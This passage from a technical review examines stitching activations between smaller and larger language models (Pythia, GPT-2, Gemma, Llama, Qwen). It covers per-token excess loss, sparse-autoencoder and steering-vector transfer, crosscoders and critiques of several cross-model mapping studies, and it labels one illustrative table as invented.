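Breaking the excess loss down by token takes little extra compute, because any script that averages a loss computes the token losses first. At each position in the test text, the researcher saves the losses of A (ℓ_A), B (ℓ_B), the up-stitch (ℓ↑) and the down-stitch (ℓ↓). A thousand texts of 512 tokens give about 511,000 positions, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. The excess loss at each position is ℓ↑ − ℓ_B for the up-stitch and ℓ↓ − ℓ_A for the down-stitch. Averaging these over all positions gives the excess losses for the whole text.

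Each position also needs labels to sort by:

- how often the token to be predicted occurs in the training text, and how often the current token does, since the map converts the vector at the current token and may do worse on rare ones
- the position in the text, which sets how much context the models have
- the kind of text, such as English prose, code or another language
- B's native advantage at that position, ℓ_A − ℓ_B.

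The mean excess for each group of tokens measures how badly the stitch does on that group. Multiplying it by the group's share of the text gives the group's contribution, and the contributions add up to the total. The example below uses **invented** numbers, chosen so that the averages match the published losses of the GPT-2 pair.

| Tokens to predict | Share | A | B | Up | Down | Contribution to up excess | Contribution to down excess |
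|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words and punctuation | 50% | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Less common words | 30% | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rare words | 15% | 6.40 | 5.80 | 6.20 | 6.80 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Names already used in the text | 5% | 3.20 | 1.80 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| All tokens | 100% | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The two directions nearly tie overall, but their excess loss comes from different tokens. Repeated names make up a twentieth of the text but account for more than a third of the up-stitch's excess loss. The down-stitch has its largest excess loss on common words and beats its host on repeated names. The up-stitch has almost the same average loss as GPT-2 small, but it is better on rare words and much worse on repeated names. If this pattern appeared in real data, the next step would be to examine how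 the small model marks a name that has already occurred.

Sorting tokens by B's native advantage needs more care than sorting by the other labels, because the two models' losses on a token differ partly by chance. If B happens to do well on a token, ℓ_B is low, which makes B seem to have an advantage and the up-stitch seem to fail, since both quantities subtract ℓ_B. If A happens to do badly, B again seems to have an advantage, but the down-stitch looks good because its excess subtracts ℓ_A. So even two models of the same size, trained from different seeds, would appear to have an up-stitch that fails and a down-stitch that succeeds on tokens where B seems better.

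The remedy is to measure B's advantage separately from the losses being sorted. If copies of A and B trained from other seeds exist, researchers can measure it on those. Otherwise, they can compute B's average advantage for each vocabulary entry on one set of documents and use those averages to sort the tokens in another set.

### Where larger models gain

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens of held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The most common loss was close to zero, and larger models got close to zero on more tokens. These tokens contributed little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 6.9 nats), depending on the model's size.

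They also followed single tokens across the sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, but more often it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues hypothesise that models acquire knowledge and skills in discrete units, so that a token whose loss drops abruptly depends on one unit and a token whose loss improves gradually depends on many. The explanation is tentative. In their artificial task, each problem needed one skill, which a model had either learnt or not, so the losses formed two clusters. They note that losses on real text do not.

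The abrupt tokens are useful for stitching whether or not the hypothesis is right. Pythia 160M predicts some tokens well that Pythia 70M predicts badly. If the up-stitch also predicts them well, the larger model's later layers can do the extra work from the small model's activations. If it does no better than the small model, the extra work probably begins in the early layers that the stitch left out. The proportions of the two outcomes give a rough estimate of s, the share of the native gap that comes from the early layers. The six published losses were not enough to estimate s. Seeds matter here too, because tokens picked for a large difference between two models will include some where the difference is due to chance.

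Rare words are a likely place to find such tokens. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size ...*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) asked why larger models' predictions match human reading times less well. They computed losses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia models of many sizes on four English corpora (stories, newspaper editorials, a novel and short passages), then divided the words into fifths by frequency. The difference in loss between large and small models was greatest in the rarest fifth.

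To find where the larger models' advantage on rare words comes from, they then gave the Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Losses rose for every model, but more for the larger ones, so the larger models had been making more use of distant text. They conclude that larger models also have stronger associations with nearby words. The same truncation works on a stitched pair. If the up-stitch's excess is much smaller with nine tokens of context than with hundreds, the small model's activations probably lack something from earlier in the text. If the excess barely changes, the fault concerns local patterns. The native gap will also shrink with less context, so both need to be reported at every context length.

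They also found that models of all sizes still predicted about equally well after 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and that the larger ones pulled ahead from step 2,000. This suggests stitching Pythia 70M to 160M as they were at step 1,000, which would need no new pretraining because the intermediate versions are public. The two models differ in width and depth but hardly at all in native loss at that step, so the choice of how to subtract the native gap would matter much less.

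### Code and other languages

Two of Chen and colleagues' experiments are relevant to whether the gap depends on the kind of text. One used probes, simple classifiers that read a property of a text from a model's activations. For each of eight yes-or-no classification datasets, they trained a probe on the 1 to 50 features of the small Pythia model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose average activation differed most between the two classes. To apply the probe to the larger model, they mapped that model's activations down and ran the small model's SAE on the result. The experiment therefore tests the down-map, even though the probe is transferred from the small model to the large one.

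On most datasets, the unchanged probe did much better than one that used random features, but it did badly on code and language. When Chen and colleagues kept the same features but retrained the probe on the larger model's activations, accuracy recovered almost to the level of a probe built on the larger model's own SAE. Results for the GPT-2 pair were similar.

Since retraining repairs the probe, the chosen features must still separate code from other text after the conversion, but their scale or offset has probably changed. Suppose a feature averages 5 on code and 0 on prose in the small model, and the probe's threshold is 2.5. If the down-map outputs 2 on code, the old probe classifies everything as prose, while a new one with a threshold of 1 makes no mistakes. A host's later layers are frozen like the old probe, so a feature can be linearly readable after the down-map and still increase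 the down-stitch's loss.

The other experiment used steering vectors to make the Gemma models answer in a different language. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 languages in Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings, by subtracting a model's average activation on English from its average activation on that language. While the model wrote, they set each activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in the target language. They then measured the fraction of answers in the target language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language. To transfer a vector, they multiplied it by P↑ or P↓, rescaled it to length 1 and remeasured the component's average value in the new model.

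| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B (up) | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B (down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Danish | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Greek | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Czech | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

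German transfers almost perfectly in both directions, and Czech transfers in neither. Greek transfers much better from the large model to the small one, scoring 0.48 out of a possible 0.85, than from small to large, where it scores 0.04 out of 0.87.

In the French and Portuguese rows, the 9B model's own vector does far worse than the one imported from the 2B model, and the same happens for Italian and Dutch. In the published table, the 9B model's own vectors score 0.09 or less for nine consecutive languages, ordered alphabetically by language code, from French to Romanian. The model can evidently answer in French, since it does so with the imported vector. A fault in computing those nine vectors seems the most likely cause, but Chen and colleagues do not discuss it. The low native scores affect one of their summary figures, the transferred score divided by the native score and capped at 1.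 At least four languages count as perfect upward transfers because the native vector failed.

Leaving out those nine languages gives a fairer comparison. Over the other eleven, the transferred vectors average 0.18 in the up direction, against 0.54 for the native vectors, and 0.26 in the down direction, against 0.49. The up-map therefore keeps about a third of the native effect and the down-map about half. This agrees with the Gemma pair's losses, which were much worse for the up-stitch, but the support is weak because Greek alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two transferred averages.

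Chen and colleagues found that a language transfers better the more often it occurs in OpenWebText, the maps' training text. The maps may therefore convert Greek poorly because little of that text is Greek. Retraining them on a mixture with more Greek and Czech would show whether this is the whole explanation. If Greek still transferred better from the 9B model to the 2B model than the other way, the next step would be to map the 9B model's own Greek vector down to the 2B model and back up, then steer the 9B model with the result. Success would show that the up-map can produce a working direction for Greek, but doesn't produce it from the 2B model's vector.

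Measuring the asymmetry by average loss on OpenWebText hides these failures. Greek is so rare there that a stitch could fail completely on Greek text and the average would hardly change. A test set with fixed amounts of code and of several languages, each scored separately, would show such failures.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between models

In symbols, an SAE computes M feature activations f from an activation x, with M much larger than the width of x, and rebuilds x from them:

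f = σ(xW_e + b_e)

x̂ = fW_d + b_d

Each column of W_e is the direction in which the SAE detects one feature, and each row of W_d is the direction it writes when that feature is active. The function σ sets most features to zero. In the SAEs for Pythia and GPT-2, it keeps only the 16 or 32 largest values. In the Gemma SAEs, each feature has its own threshold, and about 77 features exceed theirs for a typical token.

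To use A's SAE on B, Chen and colleagues put it between the down-map and the up-map. The feature activations are then

f = σ((h_B P↓ + b↓)W_e + b_e) = σ(h_B(P↓W_e) + b↓W_e + b_e)

and the output is

(fW_d + b_d)P↑ + b↑ = f(W_dP↑) + b_dP↑ + b↑.

The transferred SAE has the form of an ordinary SAE on B, with P↓W_e in place of W_e, W_dP↑ in place of W_d and new offsets, so it needs no training. It has as many features as the original SAE, but both new matrices have rank at most d_A, so it misses some of B's dimensions both when it detects features and when it writes them.

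The table gives the share of variance that each SAE fails to reproduce and the rise in next-token loss when the model continues from the SAE's output. The last two columns give the rise in loss from the round trip through A's space, first without and then with the SAE in the middle.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, SAE in A | Unexplained variance, transferred to B | Added loss, SAE in A | Added loss, round trip in B | Added loss, transferred SAE in B |
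|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Unexplained variance doubles for Gemma and more than triples for the other pairs. An SAE of the same size trained on B might also leave more variance unexplained than one trained on A, so the right baseline is B's own SAE. Both maps also contribute to the error, so these figures don't measure the error from either direction alone.

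In the GPT-2 pair, the SAE alone increases the loss by 0.08 nats and the round trip alone by 0.04, but together they increase it by 0.96, eight times the sum. For Pythia, the combined increase is about four times the sum. For Gemma, it is 0.85 nats, compared with a sum of 0.80, so the separate effects account for almost all of it.

One explanation is that the inversion penalties led the down-map to carry some of GPT-2 medium's information along directions in which GPT-2 small's own activations hardly vary. The up-map can decode this information, but GPT-2 small's SAE discards it because it learnt to reconstruct only that model's usual activations. The small loss increase from the round trip would then not show that GPT-2 small's features carry what GPT-2 medium needs. Another possibility is that the SAE's small errors do little harm in GPT-2 small but a lot once the up-map has moved them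 into GPT-2 medium. Putting the SAE into the up-stitch, between GPT-2 small's activations and the up-map, would test this. If the loss hardly rises above 3.08, the SAE's errors are harmless and the first explanation gains support.

The transferred SAE is a good starting point for training a new one. Chen and colleagues needed 30 to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance on Pythia 160M than when they started from random, even including the computation for the stitch. The transferred features also rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones, so many must have started out pointing in roughly the right direction. The features that rotate most may be the ones the stitch failed to transfer.

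### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues scored each feature by its attribution correlation. They multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the model's output table to get a weight for every token in the vocabulary, which is how strongly the feature raises or lowers that token's score if nothing else intervenes. At each position, they multiplied the feature's activation by its weight for the next token the model predicts. They did this for each feature in A and its transferred copy in B, and correlated the two series over many tokens. A feature scores close to 1 if the copy is active in the same places and favours the same tokens.

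Most features scored well above those carried by a random stitch. Some did not transfer, and a few seem to have changed sign. The measure leaves out a feature's effects through later layers. This is a serious omission in the middle of a model, where a feature may matter mainly for what those layers compute from it.

They next asked which kinds of feature transfer. They took sentences from a large corpus and had a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, rewrite each one five times. The rewrites kept the grammar, function words and punctuation but replaced the content words with unrelated ones. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about someone fostering cats, dogs and fish. They ran all six versions through the original model and labeled a feature structural if it was active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise, such as one for food. The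 labels depend only on the original SAE, not on the stitch.

For the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred consistently. Many semantic features were at the top of the range, many were at the bottom and fewer were in between. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed similar patterns.

The structural and semantic labels are noisy. Chen and colleagues point out that a feature for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewriting keeps "But". In one of their examples, the rewriting turned a sentence offering a promo code into five sentences that all still mention a discount code, a coupon or an offer code, so a feature for promotional codes would also be mislabeled as structural. The "semantic" label covers every other feature, including one for words that end in "-bility".

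Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. A larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the core mechanisms for grammar stay much the same in both models. Alternatively, the training objective may favour structural features. These are active more often and so account for more of the variance, which means that mapping them accurately does more to reduce the squared error the map is trained on.

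The objective would matter less with a better fit. An exact regression finds the best prediction for each direction of the host's activations separately, however much that direction varies, so there is no trade-off between errors along different directions. Trade-offs arise from stopping gradient descent early, from the inversion penalties, and from superposition, since two source features that share a direction must also share one conversion. Refitting the maps exactly with α = 0 removes the first two causes. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would then control for frequency. If semantic features still split into two groups, the cause is probably in the models.

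Even so, the experiment can show little about what the larger model does with its extra dimensions, because it starts from the small model's SAE. If one of the small model's semantic features fails to transfer, it may have split into several narrower features in the large model, which would fit the idea of more specific meanings, or the large model may store it in a way the maps cannot reach. The experiment never tests features that exist only in the large model, which are the ones an up-stitch is most likely to miss.

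Two kinds of structural feature kept their roles when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Entropy features write mostly into directions that the output table almost ignores. They hardly change which token is most likely, but they change how confident the prediction is. Chen and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small, and both kept their large size and their alignment with those directions after the transfer. An attention deactivation feature effectively switches off a later attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. They found one, and it had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium.

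These are case studies of three features. The attention result is also easier to get than it sounds, because GPT-2 medium has 224 attention heads after the cut where a match could turn up. The transferred feature had the opposite effect on a different head in GPT-2 medium, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids starting from either model's features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an SAE that learns one list of features for several sets of activations at once. For a pair of models, each has its own encoder and decoder:

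f = σ(h_A W_e^A + h_B W_e^B + b)

ĥ_A = f W_d^A + b_A and ĥ_B = f W_d^B + b_B

Feature i has one activation and two decoder rows, d_i^A and d_i^B. The ratio |d_i^B| / (|d_i^A| + |d_i^B|) is close to 1 if only model B uses the feature, close to 0 if only model A does, and about one half if both do. The two models can have different widths. If A is a small model and B is a larger one from the same family, the features with ratios near 1 would be a list of what the larger model adds.

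No one seems to have published a crosscoder trained on two models of different sizes from the same family. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares one model at different stages of its training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different families, mainly the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Its second pair, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, does differ in size, but also in developer, architecture and training data.

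Jiralerspong and Bricken show why an ordinary crosscoder would give a poor list of the features exclusive to one model. It is trained to reduce both models' combined error, so it tends to learn shared features. On artificial data with known answers, exclusive features emerged later in training than shared ones. They therefore reserve some features for each model and fix the other model's decoder rows for those features at zero. This recovered more of the true exclusive features, but it also labelled more shared ones as exclusive.

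They also used a stitch to check whether features were really exclusive to one model. They mapped a feature's decoder direction into the other model with a trained linear map, steered both models with it, and had a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. A feature that has a similar effect in both models is not really exclusive. Running this test in both directions between a small and a large model would complement the crosscoder.

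Crosscoders can err the other way too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, traces some apparently exclusive features to the sparsity penalty, and a different sparsity rule removes much of the problem. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) worries instead about false sharing between two independently trained models, because many supposedly shared features had decoder rows at nearly right angles. That is weak evidence, since two separate training runs have no reason to put the same feature in the same direction. (For models of different widths, the angle is not even defined.)

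Crosscoders pose a further difficulty for stitching because they use both models' activations to determine which features are active, so a shared feature may not be readable from the small model alone. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting the active features from one randomly chosen model half the time during training. After training, the features can be computed from one model's activations and decoded with another model's decoder, so the shared dictionary could serve as a non-linear stitch.

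They trained it on four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Decoding one model's features into another explained more variance than the best affine stitch in all 12 ordered pairs. But the decoding also used information from the target model, so this does not prove that the source models' activations hold information about the targets that an affine map cannot extract. Ognev and colleagues chose the active features by a joint vote of all four models, including the target, and rescaled the source's feature activations to the size of the target's. The joint vote may also partly explain why the score depended almost entirely on the target. Decoding explained 73.3% to 73.8% of the variance in Llama's activations whichever of the other three was the source, and 78.0% to 78.6% in Gemma's. A fair comparison with a stitch would select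 features using the source alone, use a fixed scale for each model, and measure the host's loss, since Ognev and colleagues compared only the variance explained.

### Ranking the large model's own features

A simpler test needs only an SAE trained on B, and pretrained ones are public for both Gemma models. It ranks B's features by how well A's activations predict them. Let e_i be the column of the SAE's encoder for feature i, so that h_B e_i, plus an offset, decides whether the feature is active. With the covariances from the exact regression, the share of this quantity's variance that no affine function of A's activation can predict is

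U_i = e_iᵀ(C_BB − C_BA C_AA⁻¹ C_AB)e_i / e_iᵀ C_BB e_i.

U_i is 0 when the feature's input is fully readable from A and 1 when none of it is. Computing U_i for every feature takes a few matrix multiplications and no training. Because most features are inactive on most tokens, U_i may mostly reflect variation that never activates the feature. It therefore helps to also run B's SAE on up-stitched activations and count how often each feature is active on the same tokens as it is on B's own activations.

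Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Semantic Convergence*. They took pretrained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and paired their features one to one, at each step matching the two unpaired features whose activations correlated best. In the middle layers, the paired features had an average correlation of about 0.60. The SVCCA similarity between the paired features' weights peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, and was about 0.35 in early layers. Random pairings averaged below 0.04. They conclude that the two models learn broadly similar features despite the fourfold difference in size.

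That is good evidence of overlap, but it does not identify the 9B features that have no counterpart. The averages cover all pairs, including those in which one-to-one matching joins features that have no good partner. One-to-one matching also understates what a stitch can carry, since an affine map can combine several of the 2B model's features to predict one feature of the 9B model.

A high U_i shows that the up-stitch loses the feature, but not that the loss costs anything. To find the cost, the researcher can start from the stitched activation and put the true values of some features back:

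h = T↑(h_A) + Σ (f_i(h_B) − f_i(T↑(h_A))) d_i,

where d_i is the feature's decoder row in B's SAE, and the sum runs over the K features with the highest U_i. The host then continues from h. Adding only the differences keeps the SAE's own reconstruction error out of the result, which matters because an SAE can cost more than the effect under study. The one Chen and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B added 0.50 nats by itself, more than twice the down-stitch's excess.

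Repeating this for K = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on gives a curve. With enough features, the curve must approach B's native loss whatever their order, so the early part matters most. Suppose restoring the hundred worst-predicted features removes half of the up-stitch's excess loss, while restoring a hundred random features that are active equally often removes a twentieth. Then a short list of features accounts for much of the gap, and a researcher can read the texts on which they are active. If the curves for the worst-predicted and random features are alike, the excess is spread over many slightly wrong features. Features can also be ranked by their effect on the loss instead of by U_i. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect, which avoids a separate run for every feature.

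If the extra dimensions represent specific meanings, the top of the list should be mostly semantic features, many of them narrow. If squared error is the cause, U_i from the exact regression should be much better than the match between stitched and native activations under Chen and colleagues' trained map, especially for rarely active features.

The same procedure can be run in the other direction, with an SAE trained on A and the regression from B. Features of A that B's activations predict badly would be the small model's intermediate steps that the large one has skipped or already completed, like b in the example where the large model kept only a and ab. Restoring them should lower the down-stitch's loss, which a poorer source cannot explain.

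## Checking the pattern on other models and other kinds of transfer

In the three pairs that Chen and colleagues stitched, no hybrid predicted text better than the smaller model alone. Other groups have moved activations, or things computed from them, between small and large models, mostly for other purposes. Some of their results seem to contradict the stitching losses, and others seem to confirm them. Differences in what each group means by "bigger" and in how much of the host still runs after the join explain much of the disagreement.

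### Joining two models after the last layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined the models after the source's last layer. An affine map converts the source's final activation, and the host contributes only its output table. They fitted each map by least squares, with a slight ridge penalty, to reproduce the host's final activations on 4,000 example texts. Many of their pairs have different tokenizers, so they matched each token to the one in the other model that ended at the same character, or to the next one to end if none did.

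They then gave each hybrid 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The table orders each pair by the models' native scores.

| Weaker model (native score) | Stronger model (native score) | Weaker into stronger | Stronger into weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (58) | Qwen2.5 7B (70) | 48 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (42) | Llama 3 8B (58) | 36 | 58 |
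| Llama 3.2 1B (42) | Qwen2.5 7B (70) | 28 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 270M (22) | Llama 3 8B (58) | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 270M (22) | Qwen2.5 7B (70) | 21 | 68 |

No hybrid scores higher than its source, and six of the ten score within two points of it. The host's own ability hardly seems to matter. Qwen2.5 7B scores 68 or 69 through the output tables of three hosts that score 22, 42 and 58 on their own.

The first row is the most useful because the smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, does better on MMLU than the larger one, Llama 3 8B. Qwen has fewer parameters, fewer layers (28 against 32) and a smaller width (3,584 against 4,096). Stitching Qwen into Llama is therefore an up-stitch by size, and it is the direction that works. So size is not what matters in this experiment, and Gorbett and Jana mostly describe the models as stronger and weaker.

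With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. The 22-point gap between the two directions for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B is much larger than that, but the 6 points that the 1B model loses on its way up could be chance. Repeating the same experiment also gave different results. In a second table, Qwen into Llama scores 70 and Llama into Qwen scores 58, exactly the two sources' native scores, so Llama no longer shows the 10-point loss from the first table. Gemma 3 270M scores at the level of guessing before stitching, so its two upward scores could not show a loss.

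Gorbett and Jana conclude that the source's capacity is the limit and the host's output table is not. This nearly follows from the design. If U is the host's output table, the hybrid's token scores are

(h P + b) U = h (P U) + b U,

which is an affine function of the source's final activation h. Everything that decided the answer happened inside the source. The passage through the host's width costs little here, since choosing among four letters depends on only three differences between scores, and even a very narrow model has room for three numbers.

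The mid-layer stitches and these hybrids are two points on one scale. Take s again as the share of the native gap that comes from the layers before the cut, and suppose that the conversion itself loses nothing. Then

L↑ = L_B + s × gap

L↓ = L_A − s × gap

L↑ − L↓ = (2s − 1) × gap.

For a cut near the bottom, s is close to 0 and the up-stitch has the lower loss by the whole native gap, while for a cut after the last layer, s is 1 and the down-stitch has the lower loss by the same amount. The raw-loss ranking therefore has to flip as the cut moves up, even if every stitch is perfect. That fits the Gemma 2 pair, the only one that Chen and colleagues cut late and the only one whose down-stitch had the lower raw loss. But the formula can't produce a difference larger than the native gap, which is 0.16 nats for that pair. The measured difference was 0.55 nats, so the position of the cut explains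 less than a third of it.

### How a weak host can gain from a map that imitates it

The right-hand column of the table shows a puzzling result for the mid-layer down-stitches. The maps learnt to reproduce the host's activations, which seemed to limit the hybrid to the host's own score. Perfect imitation of Gemma 3 270M would score 22, but the hybrid scored 68.

The likely explanation is that regression reproduces only what the source can predict, and a strong source can't predict a weak host's mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the weak model's score for the right one exceeds its score for the wrong one by 0.2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weak model then picks the right answer 58% of the time. The strong model's activation always contains the right answer but no information about the weak model's noise. The best least-squares prediction is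 always a difference of 0.2 in favour of the right answer, so the hybrid is always right.

The hybrid has perfect accuracy, but its loss is only slightly better than guessing. A score difference of 0.2 gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, for a loss of 0.60 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing and about 0.71 for the weak model. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while loss also depends on the margin. This difference in scoring alone could explain some of the contrast between these results and the down-stitches of Chen and colleagues.

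The toy example doesn't quite cover Gemma 3 270M, which, judging by its native score, seems to have no reliable preference for the right answer. But the maps learn from every token of the training texts, and at many positions both models can predict the next token. For example, in a list of options, a "B" reliably follows the option marked "A". From such positions, the map could learn how each model represents "the next token is B", and at the answer position the source then supplies the letter. Gorbett and Jana did not test this, but refitting the map on text without lettered lists would be a simple way to do so.

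A mid-layer down-stitch has neither advantage. At that depth the source may not have determined the next token, and the layers that would have done so no longer run. The host must also keep computing with activations that the regression has shrunk, whereas an output table only has to use them to rank tokens.

The closest measure to a stitching loss in Gorbett and Jana's work is perplexity. It rose by 26% (± 12) for pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 37% (± 26) for small models mapped into larger ones. These are loss increases of about 0.23 and 0.32 nats, similar in size to the excess losses in the GPT-2 pair. But each average covers only three or four pairs and the ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the two groups differ.

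In their tests of free writing, two language models graded the hybrids' answers to 100 everyday instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. Every hybrid with a source of 1 billion parameters or fewer scored between 1.0 and 1.8, even when source and host shared a tokenizer. Gemma 3 270M scored 3.4 on its own and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 4.0, so the hybrids did far worse than their sources on this test. Errors can build up over as many as 128 generated tokens, whereas an exam answer needs only one letter.

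None of the graded pairs ran a large source into a host that small, so the grades can't show whether the reverse direction would have done better. Among the larger models, Qwen2.5 14B into Llama 3 8B scored 4.43 and the reverse scored 4.31, so there was almost no asymmetry. One pair was very lopsided, but in the unexpected direction. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, scored 4.13 when mapped into Qwen2.5 14B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 1.86 when mapped into Mistral Nemo. Gorbett and Jana found that text quality depends strongly on how often two tokenizers split a text identically (a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs). Tokenizer overlap can't explain this asymmetry, though, because it is the same in both directions.

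### The sweep over depths

Gorbett and Jana also moved the join to earlier layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Where the activations come from | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the last | 67% | 0% |
| After the last block | 70% | 58% |

The hybrids scored 0%, which is worse than guessing, because they produced fragments of rare words instead of answer letters. Gorbett and Jana conclude that two models are compatible only in the last one or two layers, in the form of their outputs, and that this compatibility isn't evidence of shared reasoning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result, in which GPT-2 models stitched near the middle lost only about 0.3 nats.

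Overfitting is one possible explanation, but a perfect fit to the training data was all but impossible. Gorbett and Jana fitted the maps to about 1.55 million token pairs, so a map into Llama had to reproduce some 6 billion numbers with only 14.7 million parameters. They report a least-squares residual of about 10⁻¹² at every depth and say that the middle layers fit the training pairs to machine precision, which would be a clear sign of overfitting in a map that then produced gibberish. The tiny residual probably measures how precisely the solver found the best map, not how well that map fits the data.

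There are also around 400 token pairs for every input dimension, which normally keeps a linear regression from overfitting badly, although the effective number is lower because tokens from the same question resemble one another. Their learning curve for a different pair, Olmo 3 7B into Llama 3 8B, also suggests little overfitting. The test loss fell quickly up to 1,000 texts and then stayed at about 0.86, while the training loss rose from 1.41 to 1.54 as they added more texts. They interpret the rise as overfitting, but overfitting pushes the training loss below the test loss, and here it stayed well above.

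A more likely reason is that the converted activation went straight to the host's output table, skipping the host's remaining layers. Gorbett and Jana describe the sweep as generation through the output table and do not state whether the later layers ran. If they did not, a score of 0% would be expected, because even a model's own activations from halfway up usually don't decode correctly through its output table. One could test this without a map by sending the host's own activation from the same depth along the same path. If that also scores 0%, the sweep is not evidence about whether the middle layers of the two models match.

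The same control would help explain the odd result one block before the end, where Qwen into Llama loses 3 points and Llama into Qwen loses everything. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a map into a wider space is more forgiving than one into a narrower space. However, the map from Llama into Qwen has the same shape after the last block, where it preserves Llama's full native score of 58. More plausibly, Llama's output table can decode an activation that hasn't passed through its last block, and Qwen's can't. The asymmetry would then come from the two hosts rather than the maps.

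### Forty-two pairs with nearly equal retrieval

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* covers far more pairs, and at first sight it finds almost no asymmetry. It trains maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, MATCHA, converts the activations from all of a source model's layers together. For each target layer, a small attention network mixes the source layers' activations in proportions that depend on the prompt. A matrix and a feed-forward network, which all layers share, then turn each mixture into a predicted activation. MATCHA trains on about a thousand prompts and uses only the last token of each.

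The main scores come from a matching test on 300 new prompts. Recall@1 is how often the true target activation nearest to a converted activation comes from the same prompt. Precision@1 is how often the converted activation nearest to a true one comes from the same prompt. Random guessing would be right once in 300 tries on average.

| Measure | "Bigger" into "smaller" | "Smaller" into "bigger" |
|---|---|---|
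| Recall@1 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Precision@1 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Overlap of each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after conversion | 0.433 | 0.413 |
| The same kind of overlap, after applying the target's output table | 0.422 | 0.449 |

The largest difference is 0.039, and two of the four measures favour the upward direction.

In this study, "bigger" means having more layers, so mapping Qwen2.5 3B (36 layers) into Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) counts as going from bigger to smaller. Of the 18 pairs in that group, 3 have a target with more parameters than the source, and 6 have a wider target. Another 6 pairs count as "comparable size" because all their models have 28 layers, although those models include Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. Sorting the pairs by width or parameter count might show a larger difference than sorting by depth does.

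The labels are probably not the main reason, though. Matching prompts is much easier than supplying a host with everything it needs. Let V be the total variance of the target's activations and R² the share of it that a map predicts. For a least-squares map, the expected squared distance from a converted activation to the target's activation is (1 − R²)V for the same prompt and (1 + R²)V for an unrelated one. At R² = 0.3 these are 0.7V and 1.3V, so the right prompt is usually the nearest, even though the map misses 70% of the variance. A host that had to continue from such an activation could do very badly.

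The result also fits the finding that each activation is enough to identify its whole text. If the activations of small and large models both contain enough to tell prompts apart, retrieval should work in both directions, even if the small model's activations lack other information. A plain linear map from one source layer to one target layer, which the study used as a baseline, is also nearly symmetric, with a recall@1 of 0.617 for "bigger" into "smaller" and 0.627 for the reverse. So the near-symmetry doesn't come from MATCHA's non-linear parts or its mixing of layers.

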